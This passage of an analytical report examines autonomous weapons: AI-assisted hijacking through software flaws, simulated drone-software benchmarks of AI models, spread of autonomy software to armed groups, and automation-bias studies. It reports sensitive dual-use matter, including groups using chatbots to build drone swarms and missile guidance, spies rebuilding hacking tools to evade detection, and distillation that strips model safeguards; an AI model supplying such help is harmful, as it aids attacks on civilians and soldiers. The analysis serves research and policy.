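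It is unclear how much freedom these agents will have. A Cyber Command official said in April 2026 that "we would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The Army's plan may be consistent with this, since an agent could find its own way through a network and still wait for a person's approval before doing any damage.

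### Weaknesses in cryptography

A weakness in the mathematics behind cryptographic signatures could let an attacker forge orders to a drone without stealing its key. It would also affect every weapon that used the same method, even if their makers had made no mistakes.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies do not name an algorithm or mention weapons, so their statement is not evidence that anyone can now forge orders to a drone. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

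Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A weapon that uses an affected method would remain vulnerable until its owner replaced the cryptography in both the weapon and the equipment that sends it orders.

### Writing software for weapons

The best public evidence on building such weapons comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). Five models wrote flight software for a simulated small drone. The software had to guide the drone to a vehicle that somebody had already pointed out, drop a load on a target, and reach a destination when satellite positioning was missing or false. After each simulated flight, a model could study the results and revise its software.

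The table gives some of the scores. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it on their own computers. The other four models are Anthropic's.

| Model | Vehicle hit, easiest setting | Vehicle hit, all settings | Load dropped within 5 metres, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 20% | 28% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% | 4% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% | 7% |
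| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | Almost none |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% | Almost none |

The easiest vehicle to hit was parked and brightly coloured. None of the models could consistently hit one that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. On the navigation task, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route when satellite signals were reliable. When the signals dropped out, Opus 5 came within five metres of the destination on about a third of its flights. All the models did badly when false positions drifted slowly from the true ones.

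Anthropic had no human baseline for the drone tasks, so the scores cannot show whether a model is better or cheaper than an engineer. It compared models with people only on intelligence work, such as finding out where a photograph was taken. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best players of GeoGuessr, an online game about guessing locations. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could look around the scene. Locating photographs would also be more useful for finding a person to attack than for building a weapon.

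Anthropic considers the drone scores a minimum estimate of what its models can do, because the models had no internet access, no finished software to build on and no human help. It also reports that its investigators have caught real users getting help from its models with such work. But the images in the simulation were much simpler than reality, and Anthropic accepts that nothing can replace testing on real hardware.

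Better scores might not help builders much. Ukraine already puts AI guidance on large numbers of drones, and a group that can buy a finished guidance unit does not need a model to write the software. A group without a supplier would gain more. O'Neill and colleagues thought in 2024 that the skills for improvised weapons were already common, and that the main obstacle was making many of them without attracting attention. An AI model cannot supply airframes or explosives, or hide a factory. Anthropic also expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 advanced weapons, design accounted for $20 million of the $70 million total, so free design would cut the total by less than a third.

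### What defenders gain

Owners can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software. One release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. An earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes.

This weakens Anderson's argument that a defender has little chance of finding the particular bug an attacker will use. He assumed that both sides search at random. If both use similar models on the same program, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the owner can search first. The owner also has the source code, which an attacker usually lacks. In Xiao and colleagues' test, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 Firefox flaws in all 50 attempts, so a model can be very consistent about which flaws it succeeds with. However, this is only weak evidence about searches in which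 the model has no repair to guide it.

The Pentagon is using AI to defend its systems. Katie Sutton, its head of cyber policy, sees a "huge opportunity" to find and repair flaws and to write safer code from the start, according to DefenseScoop's *Amid concerns sparked by Mythos*. The exercise on classified systems was a defensive use, and The Next Web reported afterwards that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had authority to keep using Mythos on classified networks. According to DefenseScoop, a task force that the Army's cyber command set up in April 2026 has already used AI agents to play the attacker in tests and is exploring agents that hunt for threats on the Pentagon's network.

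Defensive agents can create new weaknesses. An Army official warned that vulnerable agents on a network would make matters worse because an enemy could attack them, according to DefenseScoop. Defenders can also lose access to the best models. In June 2026, a government directive led Anthropic to temporarily disable Mythos 5 for all its customers. Attackers who have downloaded an open-weight model don't face this risk, because nobody can withdraw it from them.

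### Slow repairs and the open-weight lag

Finding a flaw in a weapon doesn't protect it until the owner repairs the flaw. In Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an investor says, "Remediation still moves at human speed." Sutton wants the Pentagon to make repairs in minutes or seconds rather than days or weeks, but admits that the Pentagon's many old systems are an obstacle.

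Weapons are slow to update, partly because a faulty update could make a weapon miss or attack the wrong target. The owner therefore has to test each update, which can take months. Some weapons also have to travel to receive it, and an army in the middle of an offensive may not want to spare them. Xiao and colleagues expect the greatest danger for equipment that is hard to update, such as industrial controls and medical devices. They did not study weapons, but many weapons are also hard to update.

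Weapon makers do not normally publish their software fixes, so an enemy usually cannot compare versions as the researchers did with Windows. But some weapons contain commercial or open-source software whose fixes are public. An enemy who knows that a drone uses this software can study the published fix and attack drones that still have the old version. An army that captures one drone before an update and another after it can compare the software on the two.

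This kind of attack no longer requires a restricted model. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by six to seven months. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in 2025. A single test can make the gap look smaller. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding known flaws, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). However, Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws.

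Because of this lag, a weapon's owner who starts using a closed model as soon as it comes out has about six months to find and fix flaws before everyone can download a model as good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding the flaws takes one month, preparing and testing the repairs takes four, and getting them to every deployed weapon takes five. The last weapons to be repaired would then be exposed for three or four months. An owner who skipped the search would stay exposed until somebody else revealed the flaws, perhaps by exploiting them.

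The head start applies only against attackers who rely on open-weight models. A state might have a stronger model of its own or get access to a closed one. The lag may also change. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such abilities can no longer be kept out of malicious hands. Even if that is true in the long run, a six-month delay would still help an owner who can make repairs in five months.

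Cheap drones are partly an exception. They last such a short time at the front that new ones with newer software soon replace them, so an old flaw may disappear without anyone updating the drones already in use. But the maker still has to find the flaw, and a small workshop may have nobody to look for it.

### Which side has moved further

AI has cut the cost of finding and exploiting flaws in ordinary software by more than it has been shown to cut the cost of building weapons. The evidence on software flaws includes prices, as well as tests by a government body that has no product to sell. For building weapons, most of the evidence comes from one company's simulations, and software is only part of the cost.

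The cost of hijacking a weapon may not have fallen by the same amount. Pentagon testers took full control of one weapon system within a day, long before these models existed. For badly protected weapons, finding a flaw was never the main expense. A hijacker still has to reach the weapon and use control of its computers to choose its targets, and none of the AI tests measured either step on a weapon.

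AI is likely to help hijackers most with advanced, well-protected weapons, because finding a flaw in them used to take the most expert work. But the owners of those weapons are also the most likely to have good AI models, the source code and staff to fix flaws. An attempted takeover probably costs less than it did in 2025, but its chance of success may have fallen too. Whether the average cost of a successful takeover has fallen depends largely on how quickly owners fix flaws, and there are no public figures on that for any autonomous weapon.

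Crude weapons remain easier to build than to hijack. AI makes their software somewhat easier to write, and may make flaws in poorly protected drones much easier to find. Because these drones are cheap to make, such a flaw would be of little use to someone who wanted to acquire them, but it could be very useful to an army that wanted to disable a thousand of them at once.

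## How does autonomy software reach users who ignore the laws of war?

An armed group or government that wants autonomous weapons may be able to copy someone else's software instead of hijacking weapons or writing its own. It still needs drones, explosives and people who can put everything together, but it avoids much of the expert work. It also does not have to keep the original owner's limits on targets, areas and human approval.

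### Why software spreads differently from weapons

Unlike missiles, which leave the owner's stores and can each be fired only once, a recognition model stays with the government that shares it. The ally that receives it can install it in any number of drones or pass it on. Copying the model is almost free and removes nothing from the owner's stores, so the owner may never learn of it. If the ally proves unreliable, the owner can stop sending updates but cannot get the copies back.

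According to GIGA, the software that lets an armed drone identify and track people is identical to the software in drones that deliver medicine. Arms control has usually worked by restricting special materials, watching factories and limiting exports of weapon parts. GIGA argues that these methods fail when the critical component is software, which people can write anywhere and send across borders instantly. But GIGA goes too far in calling the spread of autonomous weapons "impossible to monitor", since investigators regularly trace the parts in drone wrecks, and an AI company has caught several weapons programmes using its models.

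Anyone who copies autonomy software still has to fit it to a particular aircraft, camera and computer, and a model trained on Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields may do badly elsewhere. Somebody with a stolen copy also gets no updates when the enemy changes its camouflage, which matters most against an army that adapts quickly. But a model that only has to recognise trucks or people may stay useful for years.

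Copying software saves a larger share of the cost for a group that wants a few weapons than for an army that wants many. The invented advanced weapon from the earlier cost comparison cost $20 million to design and $50,000 each to make. If copied software saved $15 million of the design cost, an army that wants 1,000 weapons would pay $55 million instead of $70 million, a saving of 21 percent. A group that wants 20 would pay $6 million instead of $21 million, a saving of 71 percent. Copying also makes hijacking less attractive. The hijacker who spent $10 million to capture 600 of these weapons needed a 24 percent chance of success to do better than a builder, but would need 30 percent if the builder could copy the software.

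### Sales, gifts and proxies

The simplest way to get autonomy software is to acquire a weapon that already contains it. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of the Kargu, a small armed drone made by the Turkish company STM, with a claimed "autonomous hit" capability and face recognition. Citing the UN, he wrote that non-state actors had received Kargus and that the drones were used in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. This is good evidence that a weapon marketed as autonomous reached armed groups, but it does not show that any Kargu chose its own target there, because a pilot can also fly a drone with an autonomous mode.

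Sudan is the main current case of supply to a proxy. The army has been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026) blames the United Arab Emirates, which has denied arming the RSF. An interview about the article, *Inside Sudan's Drone Warfare Laboratory* (Zaidan and Parcover, 2026), describes Sudan as a testing ground for competing Chinese and Turkish systems. Both sides were still acquiring armed drones and loitering munitions in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *While Washington Calls for an Arms Embargo, Sudan's Arms Market Increases* (2026).

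A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both sides in Sudan's war had seriously violated the laws of war in their drone operations, according to a September 2026 post by the Darfur Network for Human Rights on allAfrica. The mission also said that foreign weapons and technology were helping both sides strike distant civilian areas, according to Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026). So outside suppliers are sending advanced drones to forces with a record of unlawful attacks. There is less evidence that these drones select their own targets. GIGA lists Sudan among the wars with heavy use of autonomous weapons, but doesn't name it as the location of any of its five examples.

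A weapon's new owner can also make it more autonomous than its original designer did. The Iranian-designed Shahed drone originally flew only to preset coordinates. Russia has fitted at least one Shahed-type drone with a small commercial computer made by the American company Nvidia, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. Ukrainian intelligence, which examined the wreck, believes the computer could let the drone recognise targets and steer itself at the end of its flight.

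Allies share such software openly. Ukraine helped Britain develop the swarm that picked its own targets in the Welsh trial. Britain accepts the laws of war, but every additional army, contractor and laboratory with a copy is another place from which the software could leak to users who ignore those laws.

### Civilian parts and open code

Russia used civilian parts in its V2U loitering munition. Ukrainian military intelligence examined recovered examples and said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Its main computer combined a Chinese circuit board with an Nvidia module, and other Western parts had reached Russia despite sanctions.

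*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that the V2U is probably a fully autonomous weapon. The drone lacks the communication equipment an operator would need to control it, and V2Us flying together appear to coordinate by recognising markings on one another. As with the Zaporizhzhia drone, the evidence comes largely from Ukraine, and part of it is the absence of radio equipment.

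Bondar's report also covers 705 AI-relevant parts that investigators recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, as did 69 percent of the memory hardware and 57 percent of the processors. China supplied less than 9 percent. These figures are based on the number of parts, not their value. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics, which a buyer can get without looking like an arms manufacturer.

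According to Bondar, Russia similarly adapts open-weight AI models, such as the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. These models mainly process language, so they seem better suited to staff work than to recognising vehicles from a drone. But a small language model can also run on a drone and choose between simple actions, and one group of Russian developers planned to use one this way.

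Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of developers whom the company caught using its model Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers who mixed civilian and military work. They wanted an onboard language model to decide whether to attack, observe or return, and the drones to select targets and detonate without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that a complete drone flew with the software. The developers said Russian state bodies had funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this.

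A second group in the same report, based in northern Yemen, worked on guided rockets and missiles. It used Claude to adapt a freely available autopilot to the kind of computer found in phones. Several copies of Claude worked at once, one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

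Civilian developers also supply their own armies. In Russia, according to Bondar, engineers and volunteers develop drones in garages, troops try them in battle, and the state pays to standardise and mass-produce the designs that work. Ukrainian engineers increasingly use open-source technology, according to CSIS. A group without state backing can copy the garage development much more easily than the mass production.

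### Capture, theft and people who move

The Zaporizhzhia wreck is the best-documented case of software reaching an enemy through captured equipment. A state with specialist laboratories obtained it, and an armed group might learn much less from it.

AI models could narrow that gap. Former members of Nigerian jihadist groups said in interviews that fighters had asked AI systems how to use newly seized weapons, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst, an analyst at a Washington think tank, imagines militants in Africa capturing a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate and using AI to find and translate a manual. He thinks the same could happen with captured tanks and anti-aircraft systems. But a manual explains how to use a weapon as its maker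 intended, and extracting or altering the weapon's software requires different skills.

Theft can provide a better copy than capture, because the thief may get the software in the form its developers use. Anthropic describes Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state, who stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Such a kit contains the tools and code that other programmers need to build on a product. The spies then spent several days working out how the vision system was designed, which parts it used and who supplied them. They also learned about a product the company had not announced and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

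The spies used AI for much of this work, including rebuilding their hacking tools whenever security software detected them. The case is an early example of AI making autonomy software easier to steal, which may prove as important as AI's effect on hijacking. The spies worked for a state that already had autonomous drones, and Anthropic reports no theft of this kind by an armed group.

People can carry knowledge to a new employer or country without taking any files. GIGA says that many Iranian scientists learned their skills in civilian research programmes at Western universities and later applied them to military work in Iran. It adds that Iranian agents posing as businesspeople bought civilian components abroad. Iran has also passed on its own knowledge. Russell quotes a Washington Post report that Iran's Quds Force trained militants to modify commercial drones for military use.

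Zaidan and Parcover raise the possibility that drone expertise from Sudan will spread across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, to groups such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Experienced pilots and mechanics could move there after the war, but they would bring knowledge of the drones they had used, which for most of them were probably piloted. These cases all concern general skills, and none involves an engineer who left a weapons company with its autonomy software.

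### Limits that a new holder can remove

In a drone like Scaleout's, the mission software applies the limits that people set, and a separate model recognises objects. A new holder who can edit the mission software can change these limits without changing the difficult parts. They could, for example, enable the kind of automatic firing that DevDroid left out of its machine guns.

How much work it takes to get around the software's limits depends on what the new holder has. A licensed user or a thief with the source code may need only minor edits. Someone with a captured weapon may first have to get past encryption, or extract the recognition model and write new mission software around it. A buyer might ask the manufacturer to leave out the limits.

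Physical limits are harder to remove from a particular weapon than software limits. Russell suggests building remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that a software change cannot make them autonomous. This would not stop someone from copying autonomy software into another drone that has the connection.

A recognition model's training limits what it can target. A model trained only on radar vehicles cannot pick out people, so a new holder who wants to attack people has to retrain it or find another model. The Russian freelancers trained theirs on combat footage they had collected from Ukraine. According to Anthropic, they divided targets into "enemy" and "friendly", included "person" among the possible targets, and put Russian equipment on a list of things to spare. Anthropic mentions no similar protection for civilians, and a civilian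 car would not fit either of the two main categories.

Safeguards on AI models can disappear in a similar way. Anthropic banned the Yemeni group's accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude. Anthropic also accuses people linked to the Chinese firm Alibaba of training Qwen models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, and warns that the copied abilities come without Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it has an interest in making this claim. If the accusation is correct and Russia adapts those Qwen models, an American company's work will have contributed to Russian military software through two sets of developers it does not control.

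### What indifference to the law saves

Software can recognise a tank mainly by its shape. Recognising who may lawfully be attacked is much harder, because fighters and civilians may wear the same clothes and drive the same trucks, and a soldier in uniform may be wounded or trying to surrender. A lawful user who wants a weapon to attack people in a town has to solve this problem, keep a person involved in the decision, or avoid using the weapon there. A user who does not care whom the weapon kills can use it without doing any of these.

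Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon's camera can see 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters. Its recognition model correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians. It therefore flags 18 fighters and 49 civilians, so 73 percent of the people it would attack are civilians.

The laws of war set no fixed ratio, but suppose a careful army required that civilians make up no more than a tenth of the people flagged. The model could then wrongly flag only two of the 980 civilians, or 0.2 percent, so the army would need a model that wrongly flagged about 25 times fewer civilians than the existing one. An indifferent user could use the existing model, and someone who wanted to kill anyone in the area would need only a program that detects people.

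Users who ignore the laws of war save on more than the recognition model. A careful army has to collect pictures of civilians in many settings, test the weapon in realistic conditions, and repeat much of this work after each update, and it may cancel a weapon that fails. An indifferent user can release the first version that flies and learn from its failures in combat. Building and copying are therefore cheaper for such users than for the armies they fight, so they have less reason to attempt a costly hijacking.

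*AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) makes a similar argument about terrorists. Fishman formerly led Facebook's work against dangerous organisations, and he discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI firms. He argues that weapons that choose their own targets may hit the wrong thing, that an expensive weapon may fail and be wasted, and that killing the wrong people has political and moral consequences. He expects these problems to restrain states more than terrorists, who often accept imprecise weapons and attack poorly defended targets with cheap ones.

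Fishman thinks drones running open vision models could already distinguish vehicles by size, or people by clothing, skin colour or gender. That would be too crude for most military purposes but enough for some terrorist groups. He does not expect such drones to transform the front in Ukraine, where troops hide and use countermeasures. Ignoring the laws of war therefore gives attackers the greatest advantage where civilians are exposed and nobody is jamming the drones or shooting back.

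A group that ignores the laws of war is still worse off if its drone kills its own fighters, wastes its warhead on an empty car, or kills people whose support the group needs. Fishman notes that many terrorist groups carefully control how much violence they use. A group that fights among its own supporters may want a human pilot for reasons unrelated to the law. Ignoring the law helps most when the attacker is targeting a hostile population from a distance, as some states do as well as terrorists. Bondar reports that Russia has continued to develop its use of the V2U even though the weapon has caused civilian casualties.

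### Governments and their own people

Governments could also use autonomous weapons against their own populations. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) expects police and other law-enforcement bodies, as well as armies, to use them, and argues that they threaten basic obligations under human rights law, which applies in both peace and war. In peacetime almost everyone is a civilian, so a machine would rarely need to tell fighters from civilians. It would need to judge whether someone poses a serious threat, because police may normally use lethal force only against a person who does, and that judgment is at least as hard for a machine.

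A repressive government, unlike a terrorist group, normally depends on large numbers of soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may warn the people they have orders to arrest. An autonomous weapon would do neither, so a small group of officials could use force that once needed the cooperation of thousands. A government can also buy weapons legally, put its own software in them and test them in territory it controls. Export rules meant to keep weapons from terrorists would not necessarily stop it.

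Some governments already have or want software that could find the targets. Anthropic found an Iranian user designing parts of a mass-surveillance system that would combine number-plate recognition with identifying signals intercepted from phones. Another user worked on a national platform that could recognise people by voice when they changed SIM cards, infer secret meetings, and match individuals against a national biometric register. That platform ran on local AI models, so banning the user's account did not affect it.

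Neither of these surveillance systems directs weapons. Connecting one to armed drones would still require software that could find and track a particular person from the air. Human Rights Watch is concerned about expected use, and there is no well-documented case of a government deploying an autonomous weapon against protesters or dissidents. Sudan's army has used drones inside the country in ways that the UN mission considered seriously unlawful, which suggests that the remaining obstacle in some places may be technical.

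### Is the spread inevitable?

Russell argued in 2022 that once somebody adapts civilian drone software for killing, the adapted software will inevitably spread around the world. Commercial drones could already fly through dense obstacles and follow a particular person, and he saw no practical way to stop people from sharing code. He therefore thought the only plausible countermeasure was to put controls on the drones themselves.

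Another view is that armed groups adopt autonomy only where it works better than simpler means. Russell partly agrees. He wrote that small numbers of homemade autonomous weapons would not be a very different threat from small numbers of piloted ones, which groups can easily use already. The two views can both be right, because Russell's claim is mainly about whether the code will be available and the other is about whether groups will choose to use it. Plenty of free software can steer a drone today, but most groups with armed drones do not appear to use it to select targets.

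Autonomy is more likely to be worth the trouble when jamming makes piloted drones unreliable, or when pilots are scarce, since a small group can control only a few piloted drones at once but could launch many autonomous ones. Pilots also give away their position when they transmit. According to Anthropic, the Russian freelancers included a module for locating enemy drone operators by their control signals. An operator whose drone needs no signals can't be found that way. Russell thought this would make assassination from a distance a greater problem.

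The price of guidance also matters. According to CSIS, drones with AI-enabled navigation on the Ukrainian front can often do with one or two aircraft what otherwise takes eight or nine. A unit that needs two guided drones instead of eight piloted ones saves money if guidance adds less than three times the price of a piloted drone to each. A group attacking an isolated outpost without jammers may need only one piloted drone, in which case guidance wouldn't reduce the number it needs. CSIS adds that guidance reduces the skill an operator needs, which could matter to a group with few trained pilots even without jamming.

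Russell's claim has held up fairly well for basic guidance, which people in Ukraine, Russia and Yemen have developed from freely available software or models. It is less convincing for software that can reliably choose the right target on a contested battlefield. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target or retrain the model for new conditions. Bondar's judgment on the V2U, less than a year later, suggests that Russia may have overcome some of these limits, but with the resources of a state.

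### How far armed groups have gone

The best evidence of how non-state actors use drones comes from jihadist groups in West Africa, because several of them recently began using armed drones and researchers have followed their progress. On 24 December 2024, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which split from the Nigerian group Boko Haram, attacked a Nigerian base with four drones carrying locally made grenades, injuring at least five soldiers. The Institute for Security Studies' *Lake Chad Basin insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones* calls this the first known use of drones in direct combat by a terrorist group in the region. By October 2025, armed drones played a key part in four simultaneous ISWAP attacks on Nigerian forces, according to *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026).

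JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, has carried out more attacks. In February 2025 it used small piloted racing-type drones to drop improvised bombs on military posts in Burkina Faso, and it made six more drone attacks in March, according to GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology. The attacks in northern and eastern Burkina Faso caused no casualties or damage, while one in Mali killed a militia member and seriously injured about a dozen others. The conflict monitor ACLED has since counted 69 JNIM drone strikes in Mali and Burkina Faso and one in Togo, according to Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*.

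None of these accounts describes a drone that selected its own target. The groups made rapid progress with cheap commercial aircraft and simple bombs, which supports the view that they adopt whatever works and have not yet needed autonomy. But some drones may have had automatic functions that nobody noticed, since few wrecks are likely to reach a laboratory like the ones in Ukraine.

The same groups have adopted AI for other purposes. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said both main factions used AI to help with weapons, planning, security and reviews of past missions. Juelich told AFP that the groups had dedicated AI units and organised training in using chatbots, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking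 to motorcycle tweaks*. One former ISWAP member said AI analysis had taught the group to send smaller, better coordinated units into battle, according to Vision of Humanity.

The interviews are valuable because they come from people who were inside the groups, but former fighters may misremember or exaggerate what a chatbot contributed. They also describe AI advising people, which is very different from software that chooses targets. The groups' ability to train members and create specialist units still matters because a group would need both to operate autonomous drones on any significant scale.

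Analyses from 2026 differ about what will happen next. Fishman, who wrote most of his article in late 2024, expects terrorist attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons within the next few years. He compares the delay in adopting these weapons with al-Qaeda's slow move to social media, which puzzled him and his colleagues in 2007 but was well under way by 2010. The comparison is imperfect because opening a social media account requires no hardware or field tests, and a group loses no equipment when a post fails.

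Writing in Breaking Defense, Brobst argues that terrorists' use of AI will most likely lead to better attacks with ordinary guns and explosives. Many attacks fail because of incompetence and poor logistics, and AI advice could help with both. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, also doubts that AI will transform terrorism overnight, but expects it to make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning easier. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, is more alarmed. She cites a Government Accountability Office test, published in November 2026, in which four leading chatbots all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks.

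These forecasts are compatible, because a group could use chatbots for years before it tried an autonomous drone. The evidence from West Africa fits Brobst and Subrahmanian's forecast better so far, but it comes from places where piloted drones still work. Fishman recommends that likely targets install electronic countermeasures, which would protect them against most drones that armed groups now fly. But jamming drove Russia and Ukraine to put guidance software on board their drones, and groups that begin losing drones to jamming will have the same reason to do so.

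## How does growing trust in machine judgement change these risks?

A person who reviews a machine's choices can stop a corrupted weapon or reject a false target, but only if they are willing to doubt the machine. Armed forces are relying on software for more of this judgement. In its 2026 war against Iran, the United States reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Heavier use does not prove that individual soldiers trust such software more, because they may have orders to use it or no time to do anything else.

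### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person may act on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher. Or a person may fail to act because the software gave no warning, as when an air-defence crew overlooks an aircraft that set off no alarm. The opposite tendency, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

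People tend to check a machine less after it has worked reliably for a long time. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was always very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

One likely reason people check reliable software less carefully is that checking seems to achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that the software is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a proper check takes ten minutes. A reviewer would need about 167 hours to find one error. Under pressure to go faster, the reviewer can easily justify shorter checks, and nothing bad may happen for months. The reviewer also gets little practice at recognising errors.

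### Experiments on people deciding with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

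After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who had got every practice question wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had got every one right.

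These figures measure how often people changed their minds, which differs from automation bias because correcting a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. The experiment also had only ten rounds, and wrong advice was about as common as right advice, so participants had no chance to get used to a machine that was nearly always right.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent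 for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

The cadets' military education and AI training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they interpret as undue distrust. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they analysed almost equals the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and kept it.

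The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they were told the source of advice had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when they were told it was still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible if nobody has tampered with it. But if an enemy corrupts the system after testing, the same habit would lead people to trust it because of its earlier good results.

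Soldiers may be more sceptical of machine judgement when a decision could kill civilians. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a replica of a real targeting system (abstract reposted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human officer than when it came from the software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

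This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But it only compares two sources of advice, and people could trust software less than an officer and still approve too many strikes on the advice of either. The effect of extra detail could also be exploited, since an attacker who can invent a target may be able to invent the supporting details. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which some kinds of explanation made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

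An Australian study found that AI labels made little difference when people could see the target for themselves. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran the study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), by showing film clips to trainee officers. In each clip, a person produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the trainees decided whether to shoot, which they did by clicking a mouse. Some clips had correct labels imitating those of recognition software, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on the 54 trainees who saw clear footage or the 27 others who saw blurred footage.

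The trainees had room to improve. In one set of clear clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing was 94 percent if the person held a rifle but 32 percent if the person held a camera, and correct labels did not improve it. The blurred test had only 27 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. An officer reviewing a list of targets based on intercepted calls and satellite images faces a very different situation.

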